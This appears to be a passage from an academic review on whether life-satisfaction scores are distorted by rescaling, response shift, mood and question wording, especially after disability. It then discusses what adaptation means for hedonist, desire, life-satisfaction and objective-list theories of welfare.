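When the scale shifts without stretching, the corrected change equals the score people give their life today minus the score they now give their life last year, plus a constant. Both scores come from the same interview, so a man who has just married, and who thinks marriage makes people happy, may rate his single year lower for that reason. The corrected scores would then fit events well because they reflect people's beliefs about how events affect happiness.

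The same German data include 348 people who had become disabled in the past year. If rescaling were hiding a large loss, the correction should uncover it. The ordinary scores fell by 0.14 points, while the corrected scores fell by 0.15 in one version of the correction and rose by 0.09 in the other. All three estimates are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but they give no sign of a large hidden loss. The test also covers only the first year, and people may need longer to revise their idea of a good life.

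Behaviour is a harder test, because people who have only changed how they use the scale should go on acting as before. Prati and Senik used nearly 30,000 yearly responses from the German panel to test whether changes in satisfaction predicted life events a year later. People whose satisfaction had risen were slightly more likely to marry or have a child, and unemployed people whose satisfaction had fallen were more likely to have left unemployment. The corrected scores predicted marriage and childbirth better than the ordinary ones, which did not significantly predict marriage. The two did about equally well at predicting who would leave unemployment. Neither predicted whether a landlord would end someone's tenancy, as expected, since the tenant doesn't make that decision.

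These results, like the earlier ones on quitting and divorce, don't show how satisfied disabled people with a given score are. A more direct test would compare people who give the same score. If the woman who reports 6.25 really feels 5, she should be as ready to quit an unpleasant job or leave an unhappy marriage as other people who report 5.

### The shrinking effects of life events

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, tests for a stretched scale without relying on people's memories. If each step on the scale now covers a wider range of feeling, an event that hurts as much as before will lower scores by fewer points. For example, losing a job might lower a score by 0.6 points in the early 1990s and by 0.3 points later, even though it feels just as bad.

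Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German panel for 1991 to 2022 and began with thirteen events. Five had data for the whole period and a consistent effect on satisfaction: unemployment, the death of a partner, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. The average effect of these five, with more weight on the more precise estimates, fell by about 35%. If the whole fall reflects a wider scale, Germans' average score of about 7.4 in recent years would have been about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s.

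A wider scale should shrink the effect of every event by the same proportion, but the effects did not all change alike. Those of unemployment and of moving in together clearly shrank, and that of a new relationship perhaps did. Separation hurt as much at the end as at the beginning, and so did the death of a partner, once Harrison allowed for the ageing of the sample. Harrison replies that the estimates for bereavement are very imprecise, and its true effect in the last period could have been anywhere from 47% smaller to 72% larger than in the first.

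The other possibility is that some events really have become easier to bear. Losing a job is less frightening when another is easy to find, and moving in with a partner may be less of an occasion than it was in 1991. Harrison tested some explanations of this kind. Regional unemployment made no clear difference to how much unemployment hurt, and the shrinkage remained when he allowed for income. The income result is also a problem for his own explanation, because if rising living standards had stretched the scale, allowing for income should have removed some of the shrinkage.

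The estimates are similar when expressed as yearly rates. Harrison's figure implies that the German scale stretched by about 1.5% a year, compared with roughly 2% for the American series and 1.9% for the French one. But all three estimates assume that the worst possible life stayed where it was. Harrison's method can't detect a shift of the whole scale, because such a shift leaves the differences between ratings unchanged. He calculates that a downward shift of about four points would bring German satisfaction back to about 7, where it started.

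Even if these rates are right, we can learn little from them about the woman and her accident. A stretch of 2% a year would lower her score from 5 to about 4.8 over two years, but rescaling could explain her apparent recovery only if it raised her score. Rising national wealth and a disabling injury would change how people use the scale in opposite directions and for different reasons.

### Patients who rank their own illness

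The evidence on illness is more direct. Patients might rate their own condition more highly than outsiders do simply because they give higher ratings in general. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), reasoned that such patients would also give higher ratings to dandruff, insomnia and paraplegia, so their own disease would keep its rank. If patients instead saw their own disease differently, only its rating would rise.

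Researchers recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither, and asked them to rate 25 conditions from 0 (a quality of life no better than death) to 100 (an ideal quality of life). The conditions ranged from wearing glasses for driving to being paralysed from the neck down, and included misfortunes unrelated to health, such as working for a boss one hates.

Lung patients rated and ranked lung disease higher than people without it did, and diabetes patients did the same for diabetes. Each patient group's answers about the other disease did not differ from those of other people without that disease. All three groups gave the same average rating across the list and used the same range of numbers, so there was no sign of rescaling.

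Patients rated their own lives lower than other participants did, at 73.0 for lung disease and 78.5 for diabetes, against 82.7 for everyone else. But people without lung disease had rated the described condition at 54.4, while patients who said the description matched their own case rated their lives at 72.3. Some of that gap is expected, because the patients were rating their whole lives and not only the disease.

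This study is good evidence that patients don't become more lenient raters in general, but weaker evidence about how they answer the question used in panel studies. Rating 25 conditions side by side forces people to use the same scale for all of them, whereas someone asked a single question about her own life can compare it with any lives she likes. The task may therefore have prevented the changes in scale use that the researchers were looking for. Both diseases, as described, were also fairly mild, and nobody in the study rated paralysis from experience.

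In *Compared to what?*, a follow-up with 1,865 people, Lacey, Loewenstein and Ubel (2011) had less clear-cut results, with signs of rescaling in ratings of obesity but not diabetes.

### Response shift

Health researchers study the same problem under the name of response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term to education research. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than they had before it, yet told interviewers that it had helped. Howard suspected that they had learned what dogmatism was and now judged themselves more strictly. He proposed asking people at the end of a course to rate how they had been at the beginning, a method now called the then-test. The remembered scores that economists use work on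 the same principle.

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives an invented example. Bill rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decides the 8 should have been a 6. On his present scale, his pain has therefore improved by one point, not three.

The standard definition of response shift has three parts. *Recalibration*, which economists call rescaling, is a change in a person's internal standard. *Reprioritisation* is a change in how much the different parts of life matter to them. *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what they take quality of life to be. Only recalibration is purely a change in how people use the numbers. Lacey and colleagues point out that a disabled woman who comes to care less about sport and more about her spiritual life may truly be happier, while another may only have changed what she means by 70 out of 100.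 Both count as response shift, so detecting it does not show that a recovery is an illusion.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies and found that 87% reported at least one response shift. But most studies run many tests, and only 16% of the 4,868 individual tests were positive. A later paper with the same main title (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) analysed 171 studies and estimated the chance of detecting a response shift at about one in five. That chance depended much more on the method than on the patients' age, sex and illness, which explained almost none of the variation. The then-test detected a response shift 30% of the time, and statistical models of how answers relate to one another only 14% of the time.

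The average response shift that Sawatzky and colleagues found was 0.30 standard deviations, which would be about half a point on a 0-to-10 satisfaction scale with the spread of answers found in Germany. There are two reasons for caution. Most of the estimates come from then-tests, which rely on memory and share its weaknesses. Sawatzky and colleagues also had to ignore the direction of each change, because the studies covered treatments that help as well as illnesses that harm. Chance differences then don't cancel out, so the average is above zero even when nothing has changed. In studies of 100 patients, chance alone would produce an average of very roughly 0.08.

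Interviews make the process easier to recognise. Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues (2026), in *Response shifting*, reviewed 14 studies in which researchers talked to patients about how they judged their lives. In one, 15 people who had received stem cell transplants, just over half of those interviewed, indicated that they had changed their standard of a good quality of life. Some called theirs good for their age, or good considering what they had been through. Slightly more said that their priorities had changed, with work, money and a tidy house now mattering less and family and friends mattering more. In another study, men who had been treated for prostate cancer readily described their urinary and sexual problems but ignored them when rating their health, because they didn't consider them part of it.

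All 14 studies found response shift, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the review included only studies that set out to examine it. In 10 of them, the researchers mentioned other possible explanations, such as faulty recall or patients' difficulty in describing a change.

Prati and Senik cite two studies that point to rescaling after spinal injury. In the first, people's use of a quality-of-life scale changed considerably over the five years after the injury. The second compared present satisfaction with ratings of life before the injury and found substantial rescaling. However, the first study's method can't distinguish a change in how people grade their lives from a change in their priorities, and the second relies on people's memories.

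### Where the tests disagree

The ranking test found no rescaling among patients, while many then-tests and interviews found some. Part of the disagreement arises because they asked people different questions. Someone who says her quality of life is good considering what she has been through is using a standard for people like her. She has no reason to apply that standard to a list of other people's misfortunes.

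An experiment on wording suggests that people do this without being told to. Ubel, Jankovic and colleagues, in *What is perfect health to an 85-year-old?* (2005), randomly assigned about 1,000 Americans in their mid-fifties or older to rate their health on one of three scales, each running from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). One scale said only "perfect health", another added "for someone your age", and the third added "for a 20-year-old". The average rating was 73 on the first two scales and 66 on the third. Most people therefore seem to have read plain "perfect health" as perfect health for someone their age. Ratings on the plain scale still fell somewhat with age, which suggests that not everybody did.

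The difference of seven points out of 100 is useful because random assignment rules out differences in health between the groups, and participants did not have to rely on memory. Similarly, a disabled person might read "completely satisfied" as "completely satisfied for someone in my position." But the experiment concerned age and health, so we would need to run the same test on disability and life satisfaction to learn how large the effect is for them.

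Studies of other kinds, several of which Harrison reviews, mostly find less rescaling than the American series implies. Some researchers ask people to rate an invented person's life, described in a short vignette, and treat differences between the ratings as differences in how people use the scale. They usually find modest effects, though people's own lives may also affect how they see the invented one. Other researchers compared people's memories of their past satisfaction with the answers they gave at the time, and concluded that rescaling may affect about one person in ten. In a 2022 study of this kind, the economist Caspar Kaiser found that correcting for rescaling left most estimates of what affects satisfaction about the same size.

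These results conflict less than they seem to. A scale that drifts by 2% a year changes greatly over fifty years but hardly at all between annual interviews. For disabled people's recovery over two to five years, the main question is whether the injury suddenly changes how they use the scale. The then-tests and the studies of spinal injury suggest that it sometimes does, by about half a point. That would explain part of the woman's 1.25-point gain but leave more than half of it as real adaptation. This estimate is rough because the tests it relies on disagree and the direction of the average effect is unknown.

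### Question order, mood and wording

The interview itself can also change a score without any lasting change in the feeling or in how the person uses the scale. Some of the best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983, in which interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days. People called on sunny days rated their satisfaction with their whole lives more than a point and a half higher on a 10-point scale. When the interviewer asked about the weather first, the difference disappeared. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their mood as a clue to how their lives are going, unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause.

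In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked American students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first (a correlation of −0.12), but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Three years later Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai similarly found that asking people how satisfied they were with their relationship before asking about life as a whole raised the correlation between the two answers from 0.32 to 0.67.

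The early experiments were small, so they are weak evidence that these effects are typical and that life-satisfaction scores mostly reflect the weather and the previous question. The weather experiment had only 14 people in each condition, and a few gloomy respondents could have produced the result.

Larger studies have found much smaller effects or none. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) matched the weather to the answers of more than a million Americans over five years and found that most weather conditions had no relation to life satisfaction, and the few that did made a tiny difference. Stevie Yap, Lucas and others ran nine new experiments on mood and found effects that were much smaller than the original ones or absent. In 2018 a large international project, Many Labs 2, repeated the relationship experiment with 7,460 people. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question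 came first and 0.44 when it came second, so the original effect did not appear and the small difference was in the opposite direction.

Question order can greatly affect answers, as Angus Deaton and the psychologist Arthur Stone showed with Gallup's daily poll of Americans. Gallup asked a randomly chosen part of its sample about politics, including whether the country was going in the right direction, before asking them to place themselves on the ladder. Their average was about 0.6 points lower than that of people who were not asked the political questions. Deaton calculated that about three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the national average by that much. Putting a question about the respondent's personal life between the political questions and the ladder removed most of the effect.

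The samples were far too large for this effect to be due to chance. It probably survived when the others did not because the political questions came immediately before the ladder and put nearly everyone in a bad mood. A question about dating cheers some people and depresses others, which changes the correlation between the answers but need not change the average.

The numbers printed on a scale also affect people's answers. In a German survey from 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to 5 with the same words at the ends, only 13% chose a number from −5 to 0. People seem to have taken 0 at the bottom of the first scale as a lack of success, and −5 as outright failure. The man in the wheelchair might likewise avoid the bottom of one scale but not another, so his answers may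 not be comparable across surveys that number their scales differently.

Answers can also depend on the interviewer. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues reported in 1990 that people described themselves as happier to an interviewer in person than on a private questionnaire, except when the interviewer was visibly disabled. They seem to have felt awkward about telling such a person how well their lives were going. When the disabled person was instead another participant filling in a form, people reported being happier than they otherwise did, presumably because they compared themselves with him. This was a small laboratory experiment from the same period as the others, and deserves similar caution. If people do overstate their happiness to interviewers, disabled people may do so too, which would raise their scores but not their standing relative to other people in the same survey.

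Effects of this sort distort results most when researchers compare surveys that differ in design. A question that lowers everybody's score by 0.6 does not change the gap between disabled and non-disabled people in the same survey. It would distort that gap if it affected the two groups differently, as a list of questions about impairments might. In a panel study that changed the position of the satisfaction question between years, the effect would also look like a sudden loss or recovery.

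### The size of each effect

The table converts the results to a 0-to-10 scale where that makes sense.

| What changes | Evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The scale, United States, 1959–2008 | Remembered satisfaction (Prati and Senik) | Each step 2.4 times as wide, if people never adapt |
| The scale, Ukraine, 2018–2023 | Remembered satisfaction (Prati and Senik) | Hides a fall of about 2 points, if people never adapt |
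| The scale, Germany, 1991–2022 | Shrinking effects of five life events (Harrison) | Each step up to 1.5 times as wide |
| Memory over two weeks | Repeated interviews (Prati and Senik) | 0.12 points too low |
| Patients' standards | Mostly then-tests (Sawatzky and colleagues) | About 0.5 points, direction unknown |
| Patients' use of the scale for 25 conditions | Ratings and rankings (Lacey and colleagues) | None detected |
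| "For a 20-year-old" added to a health question | Random assignment (*What is perfect health to an 85-year-old?*) | 0.7 points lower |
| Sunny or rainy day | Schwarz and Clore, 1983 | More than 1.5 points |
| Weather, over a million people | Lucas and Lawless, 2013 | Close to zero |
| Relationship question first | Schwarz, Strack and Mai, 1991 | Correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Relationship question first, 7,460 people | Many Labs 2, 2018 | Correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.38 |
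| Political questions first | Deaton and Stone | About 0.6 points lower |

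## What the findings imply for theories of welfare

If rescaling explains half a point of an accident victim's recovery in reported satisfaction and the rest is real, people still disagree about what the real recovery shows. Some conclude that welfare can't consist in satisfaction, because people can be satisfied with bad lives. Others conclude only that the scores are a poor measure of welfare. Many disabled people would say their lives were never as bad as outsiders thought.

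### Three arguments

*The argument from bad lives*

1. Some people's circumstances are bad and stay bad.
2. These people nevertheless become satisfied, or always were.
3. If subjective theories of welfare are true, people this satisfied are doing well.
4. They are not doing well.

So subjective theories are false.

*The argument from bad measurement*

1. Some people's life-satisfaction scores recover after a misfortune.
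2. Their latent satisfaction recovers less than their scores, or not at all.
3. A score that rises without the satisfaction it stands for is a poor measure.

So the scores mislead, although welfare may still consist in satisfaction.

*The argument from testimony*

1. Outsiders expect disabled people to have bad lives.
2. Most disabled people report good ones.
3. Their reports are accurate.

So outsiders are wrong about which lives are bad.

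In *Which problem of adaptation* (2017), the philosopher Willem van der Deijl complains that people rarely distinguish bad lives from bad measurement. He calls the argument from bad lives axiological, because it concerns what is valuable, and the argument from bad measurement epistemic, because it concerns what we can know. He thinks the measurement problem is the more serious threat to satisfaction scores.

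### Bad lives

The evidence for premise 2 is weaker than people often suppose. In the panel studies, people who stay unemployed, poor or severely disabled tend to stay less satisfied, and many whose satisfaction recovers do so because their circumstances have improved. Better evidence comes from people who have been deprived all their lives, like the contented women in Uttarakhand, but it is disputed how bad those women's lives are.

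However, the argument does not depend on survey evidence, because it uses a counterexample to a theory of what welfare is, and a counterexample only has to be possible. Sen imagines a man whom propaganda has taught to be content with exploitation and illness. Even if nobody ever adapted to poverty, a subjective theorist would still have to say how well such a man would be doing.

Premise 3 is true of only some subjective theories. A hedonist would ask how the man's days feel, and a desire theorist would ask whether he is getting what he wants. Either could say that he is doing badly even though he says he is satisfied.

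A subjective theorist can dispute the judgement behind Premise 4. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, argues that Sen's examples mainly show the danger of holding both that welfare is purely subjective and that justice consists in distributing welfare. If both views were true, a rich man who is miserable without champagne would have as strong a claim to help as a poor man who is equally miserable without food. A subjective theorist who drops the second view can say that a contented poor man is doing well and also that his employer is robbing him.

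This reply preserves the political conclusion, but many people will feel it leaves something out. The philosopher Stephen Darwall proposed that a person's welfare is what we want for them when we care about them. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* applies this test to a child in pain and hardship. A parent would want the child to be as little affected as possible, and would also pity the child for being in that situation. If Darwall is right, the child's feelings matter a great deal to the child's welfare, but the pity suggests that other things may matter too.

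### Bad measurement and testimony

The evidence on scale use partially supports premise 2 of the measurement argument. After illness or injury, changed standards might account for about half a point, though the tests disagree. A measure with an error of that size can still distinguish a man who feels like a 7 from one who feels like a 3. The error may be much larger over decades.

Van der Deijl is right that bad measurement threatens more people's work than the argument from bad lives does. That argument is a problem only for those who think that welfare consists in satisfaction, whereas a faulty scale is also a problem for hedonists and objective list theorists who use the scores as rough evidence. How serious a problem it is for them depends on the comparison they want to make.

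As for testimony, the emergency staff and the healthy people who imagined dialysis show that outsiders can be badly wrong. Beeper checks also supported the dialysis patients' reports of their moods. But "accurate" in premise 3 could mean that people report correctly how satisfied they are, or how well their lives are going. The evidence supports the first reading, but the conclusion follows only on the second. To get from the first to the second, we have to assume that satisfied people are doing well, and the argument from bad lives is an argument against that assumption.

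Outsiders also make mistakes in the other direction, for instance by underrating pain. So it is safer to conclude that they are poor judges of how bad a condition is than that the conditions they fear are harmless.

### Which arguments fit together

Nobody can consistently use all three arguments to explain the same part of the same person's recovery. The argument from bad lives works only if the person really has become satisfied, but according to the measurement argument they have not. The argument from testimony works only if the person's report is true.

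But more than one explanation can be true of the same recovery. One could say of the woman whose score rose from 5 to 6.25 after her accident that half a point of the rise is leniency, that the other 0.75 is real, and that her neighbours would still have guessed 3. The explanation can also differ between people. An objective list theorist might believe a wheelchair user who says his life is good but deny that a malnourished woman's contentment shows that hers is. To be consistent, the theorist needs a reason to treat the two differently, such as that the list includes food but not walking.

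A hedonist can also accept that most disabled people are as cheerful as they say, but doubt that a single question about life as a whole measures their cheerfulness well.

### Eight kinds of adaptation

So far "adaptation" has covered changes that people value very differently. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, asked whether patients' adaptation makes their ratings of their own lives unfit for deciding who gets health care. Jølstad reports the eight kinds of adaptation they distinguished, which the man in the wheelchair can illustrate:

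- *Cognitive denial of dysfunction*: he doesn't admit to himself how much he can no longer do.
- *Suppressed recognition of full health*: he stops thinking about what it was like to walk.
- *Skill enhancement*: he learns to handle the chair on steep pavements.
- *Activity adjustment*: he plays chess on Sundays instead of running.
- *Substantive goal adjustment*: he stops caring about race times and sets out to become a good teacher.
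- *Altered conception of health*: he comes to think that a man who cannot walk can be perfectly healthy.
- *Lowered expectations*: he expects less from life.
- *Heightened stoicism*: he bears setbacks more calmly.

The list covers how patients adapt to illness, so it leaves out rescaling. Jølstad thinks hedonic adaptation, in which feelings fade, probably also plays a part.

Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, explains how Menzel and colleagues sorted the kinds of adaptation. New skills, activities and goals support using patients' own ratings, while denial, suppressed recognition of full health and lowered expectations count against using them. Neither Brazier nor Jølstad reports a judgment on stoicism or on a changed idea of health. Menzel and colleagues concluded that neither patients' ratings nor outsiders' guesses should decide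 alone, and that members of the public who set values for health conditions should first understand how patients rate them.

Different kinds of adaptation are hard to tell apart in real lives. *The intentional pursuit of everyday life while dying*, a study of working-aged people with advanced cancer, describes Amanda, who could no longer walk her dog and watched films with it on the couch instead, and David, who gave up shopping in person and looked at new plumbing gadgets on YouTube. David may have found another way to enjoy gadgets, or he may have learned to make do with less. Another participant, Tammy, grew excited about being able to pluck the hairs from her chin. An outsider might call that a lowered expectation, while Tammy might say that she had learned to notice small pleasures.

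Changing how one sees an event can also correct a mistake. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* describes Seda, an elderly Bosnian woman who cooked her first meal alone as a child and was frightened when her mother screamed at her for it. She still remembers the fear, but is now proud of the meal. Her new view seems better, since a child who has cooked a meal has reason to be proud. For such reasons, the paper concludes that adaptation is neither good nor bad in itself, and that even a single type can be good in some cases and bad in others.

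### What each theory implies

For a hedonist, welfare consists of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience, so habituation that dulls pain increases welfare. Learning a new skill helps only if it makes a person's days more pleasant, and denial helps just as much if it has the same effect for as long. Judging one's days more favorably does not help if they remain miserable. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* notes that Kahneman treats people's habit of playing down past unpleasantness as a bias, and that he recommended measures that don't rely on such judgments.

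On a desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one feels satisfied. Many versions count only well-informed, rational desires, as van der Deijl (2017) explains in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*. Adaptation that dulls pain is a gain if the person wanted the pain to stop, as nearly everybody does. Changes in expectations and goals are harder to assess, and the two are easy to confuse. A man who no longer expects to walk but still longs to is no better off for expecting less. If he no longer wants to walk, he has one fewer frustrated desire.

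Patients' trade-offs help to tell these cases apart. Someone who would give up 18 months of life to be rid of a colostomy still wants to be rid of it, even if they are in a good mood. *Thinking about it*, based on 1,173 internet and telephone surveys in the United States, links such answers to how often and how intensely people have negative thoughts about their health. If these thoughts are unpleasant, a hedonist should count them too, so the two theories disagree less about these patients than their good moods suggest.

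A desire can also lie dormant. In *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, Stolk and van Nooten (2005) expect that patients who have adapted to an incurable condition would value their present health less once they were offered a treatment, because they would start comparing their present health with the health they could have. A desire theorist then has to decide whether the treatment fulfils an old desire or one that the offer created.

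According to life-satisfaction theories, welfare consists in judging that one's life is going well, so any change that raises this judgement is a gain. In the aspiration model, the man who rebuilt his life and the man who merely stopped expecting much both had a satisfaction of 7, so on these theories they are doing equally well.

Rescaling, in which people change how they use a rating scale, should make no difference to welfare on a life-satisfaction theory, because it changes the number and not the judgement. But people judge their lives against a standard, and when the standard changes, it is hard to tell whether the judgement has changed or only the words. If a woman's answer rises to "good, considering" some time after she becomes disabled, she may think better of her life than she did at first, or she may be answering a different question. Hedonists have less trouble here, since how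 an afternoon feels is distinct from the number a person gives it.

An objective list theorist counts the man's new skills as a gain if they bring him things on the list, such as achievement or the company of friends, even if his mood stays the same. Lowering his expectations brings none of these things. But Jølstad argues that no plausible list can leave out suffering, so even denial does some good if the person suffers less. In his example, a botched operation scars someone's face and hands. This person gives up a busy social and professional life, stays indoors playing video games, and after a while is happy and doesn't want the old life back. Jølstad would count the happiness as good and the lost activities as bad, and then weigh the two.

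Whether a disability counts as the loss of a basic good depends largely on how specifically the list describes each good. Nussbaum's earlier lists included the use of the five senses, which would have meant that no blind or deaf person could flourish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since about 2000 she has instead written of "being able to use the senses, to imagine, to think, to reason". Under this wording, a blind woman who learns to get everything she wants from music and touch has not lost a basic good, as she would have under the earlier one.

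Adaptation can also use up good things, such as time. Stolk and van Nooten describe incontinent patients who regain control of their bowels with enemas and perhaps a special diet. These patients may be as cheerful as anyone, but they spend time on this that other people can spend on something else. Stolk and van Nooten think patients rate their lives as they are after adapting, while the public may also consider the effort it takes to adapt.

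An objective list does not always avoid the problem of adapted desires either. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* concedes that Sen and Nussbaum's approach sometimes amounts to a desire theory. This could happen when researchers ask people which opportunities matter to them. People who have always gone without something may then leave it out.

The table gives the verdicts. "Gain" means that the change by itself leaves the man better off.

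| What changes | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Life satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to discomfort | Gain | Gain if he wanted it to stop | Gain if he judges his life better | Gain in comfort only |
| New skills | Gain if his days are pleasanter | Gain if they get him what he wants | Gain if he judges his life better | Gain |
| Different activities | Gain if he enjoys them | Gain if he wants them | Gain if he judges his life better | Gain if they are worthwhile |
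| Different goals | Gain if he is happier pursuing them | Gain, unless his old wishes still count | Gain if he judges his life better | Depends on what the goals are worth |
| Lower expectations | Gain if he is less disappointed | None if he wants as much as before | Gain | None beyond feeling better |
| Denial | Gain while it cheers him | None | Gain, unless satisfaction must be informed | He feels better but knows less |
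| Not thinking about full health | Gain if he misses it less | None if he would still choose it | Gain, unless satisfaction must be informed | None beyond feeling better |
| New idea of health | None unless he feels better | None by itself | Gain if he judges his life better | Gain if the new idea is truer |
| Stoicism | Gain if he suffers less | None by itself | Gain if he judges his life better | None beyond feeling better, unless fortitude is on the list |
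| Rescaling | None | None | None | None |

Rescaling is the only row in the table where every theorist must give the same answer, so everybody has a reason to correct for it. Some of the sharpest disagreements are over the three kinds of adaptation that Menzel and colleagues distrusted. A hedonist has no ground for excluding denial from a measure of welfare, though denial might be a bad basis for allocating money. Taylor reaches a similar conclusion in *Adaptation and the Measurement of Well-being* (2014), arguing that the amount of distortion depends on the theory, but that on any plausible theory adaptation sometimes distorts the scores and sometimes improves welfare.

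Wren-Lewis (2014) suggests another use for the scores, treating happiness as an indicator of local changes in welfare. On this view, the fall in the man's happiness after the accident would show that something bad had happened to him. One could add that its later recovery needn't show that he got back what he had lost, just as a speedometer's return to zero doesn't show that the car is back where it started.

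### Plant's case against life-satisfaction theories

Philosophers usually treat the life-satisfaction theory as separate from hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, the philosopher Michael Plant argues that it is a desire theory. He starts from a case by Derek Parfit in which someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, and gives you all the doses you will ever need. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, your life would now be going better, which is hard to believe.

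Parfit's global desire theory avoids this result by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. Since you don't want to live as an addict, the addiction makes your life worse on this theory. Plant asks how a person could judge their life as a whole except by comparing it with how they want it to go. If there is no other way, the global desire theory and the life-satisfaction theory are the same.

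People do seem to judge their lives in other ways, however, by comparing them with their past, with their neighbours' lives, or with what they think they had a right to expect. A woman with a colostomy may judge her life excellent by these standards and still want, looking at her life as a whole, to have lived it without one. Plant could answer that she would presumably rate the life without a colostomy higher still, so both theories put the two lives in the same order. That seems right, but the theories could still give different answers about how well she is doing now, which is the question the disability paradox raises.

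Plant also argues that this is the only theory on which people themselves decide what makes their lives go well. He calls this feature subjectivism, but he also mentions the name agent sovereignty, which is less confusing because hedonism is usually classed as a subjective theory too. To see its appeal, suppose a painter is poor, rejected and miserable, but firmly believes that painting is a better life for her than accountancy. A hedonist who thinks she would be happier as an accountant must say she is wrong about what is good for her.

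Plant raises an objection to agent sovereignty that he calls *automaximisation*. If my life goes as well as I judge it to go, I can make it perfect by deciding that it is. He compares the problem to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love things because they are good, or things are good because the gods love them. If I judge that my life is going well because it *is* going well, then something other than my judgement makes it go well.

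The best reply to the objection that people could raise their welfare by deciding to be satisfied is that they can't decide this, any more than they can decide to believe that it is raining. If they could, Germans who had been unemployed for five years would presumably have done so, but their satisfaction scores stayed low. Someone who calls their life perfect while still wishing for a different one has changed what they say about it without becoming more satisfied.

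This reply answers the objection if standards would have to change quickly, but not if they can change slowly. People's standards do fall in some areas of life, and a friend or therapist can help lower them. If the man in the wheelchair came to want nothing that he lacked, a defender of agent sovereignty would have to agree that his life was perfect. Plant adds that a government that accepted the theory should consider persuading people to rate their lives more highly instead of making them healthier or richer. Automaximisation therefore raises the same problem as the argument from bad lives, except that the person lowers their own standards on purpose.

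Plant also objects that the theory leaves out too many beings. Dogs feel pain but presumably can't judge how their lives are going overall, so the theory implies that setting fire to a dog does not reduce its welfare. He says the same of people with cognitive disabilities, which is too sweeping. Jølstad cites a study in which nearly 99% of people with Down's syndrome said they were happy with their lives, so many people with intellectual disabilities can answer such questions. The objection does apply to people whose disabilities are so severe that they can't answer them.

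A defender of life-satisfaction theories might say that welfare is happiness for those who cannot judge their lives and satisfaction for those who can. Plant replies that somewhere in our ancestry, a parent who narrowly lacked this ability must have had a child who narrowly had it. It would be strange if welfare were a different thing for each of them. If the ability comes in degrees, a person's judgement could count for more as the ability grows, but the defender would then have to say how to weigh judgement against happiness. Plant leans towards hedonism but still thinks life-satisfaction surveys are worth running, because they are cheap and probably correlate with welfare on most theories.

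### Haybron's doubts

The philosopher Dan Haybron, whom Plant quotes, doubts that the judgements track welfare at all. Lives contain good and bad things of very different kinds, and most people have no settled view of how to add them up, so the answers they give are largely arbitrary even by their own standards.

Plant replies that this doesn't matter if agent sovereignty is true, since people may then judge their lives however they like. But in Gallup's poll, people who had just answered questions about politics rated their lives about 0.6 points lower. If any judgement a person makes settles their welfare, the interviewers made those people's lives go worse for a few minutes, which is hard to accept. A defender would do better to count only judgements that are stable and that the person would stand by on reflection. A single answer to an interviewer would then be only limited evidence of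 the judgements that count.

Haybron also has doubts about the word "satisfied", which he thinks shows whether people find their lives good enough, not how good they find them. A person may think that their life is going badly and still be satisfied, because things could be worse. The disability findings fit this account well, since someone who nearly died in an accident may set the bar for "good enough" at being alive. Norms of modesty and gratitude may also lower that bar. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* quotes a care home resident who began to mention something that annoyed him and then told the interviewer to forget it.

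Plant answers that a life-satisfaction theorist can drop the word "satisfaction" and say that welfare consists in judging how well one's life is going. This is a good defence of the theory, but most statistical offices ask how satisfied people are, so a Haybron-style worry about the survey scores remains even if the theory is sound. The Cantril ladder is less open to this worry because it does not mention satisfaction.

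### Sumner's conditions

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) defends a life-satisfaction theory with two conditions, which Plant summarises. A person's satisfaction must be *informed*, meaning that they would still be satisfied if they knew the relevant facts. On this theory, a man who is satisfied with his life but would be miserable if he knew that his wife was unfaithful is not doing well. The satisfaction must also be *autonomous*, meaning that it is truly the person's own and not the product of manipulation.

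These conditions explain why some contentment is suspect without assuming that the contented person's life is bad, so they avoid the circularity that Barnes objected to. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not know that their living conditions were unhealthy, so their earlier contentment was uninformed. Propaganda produced the contentment of Sen's exploited man, so it was not his own. The man in the wheelchair meets both conditions. He remembers walking and knows more than his neighbour about life in a wheelchair, and nobody tricked him into liking his life.

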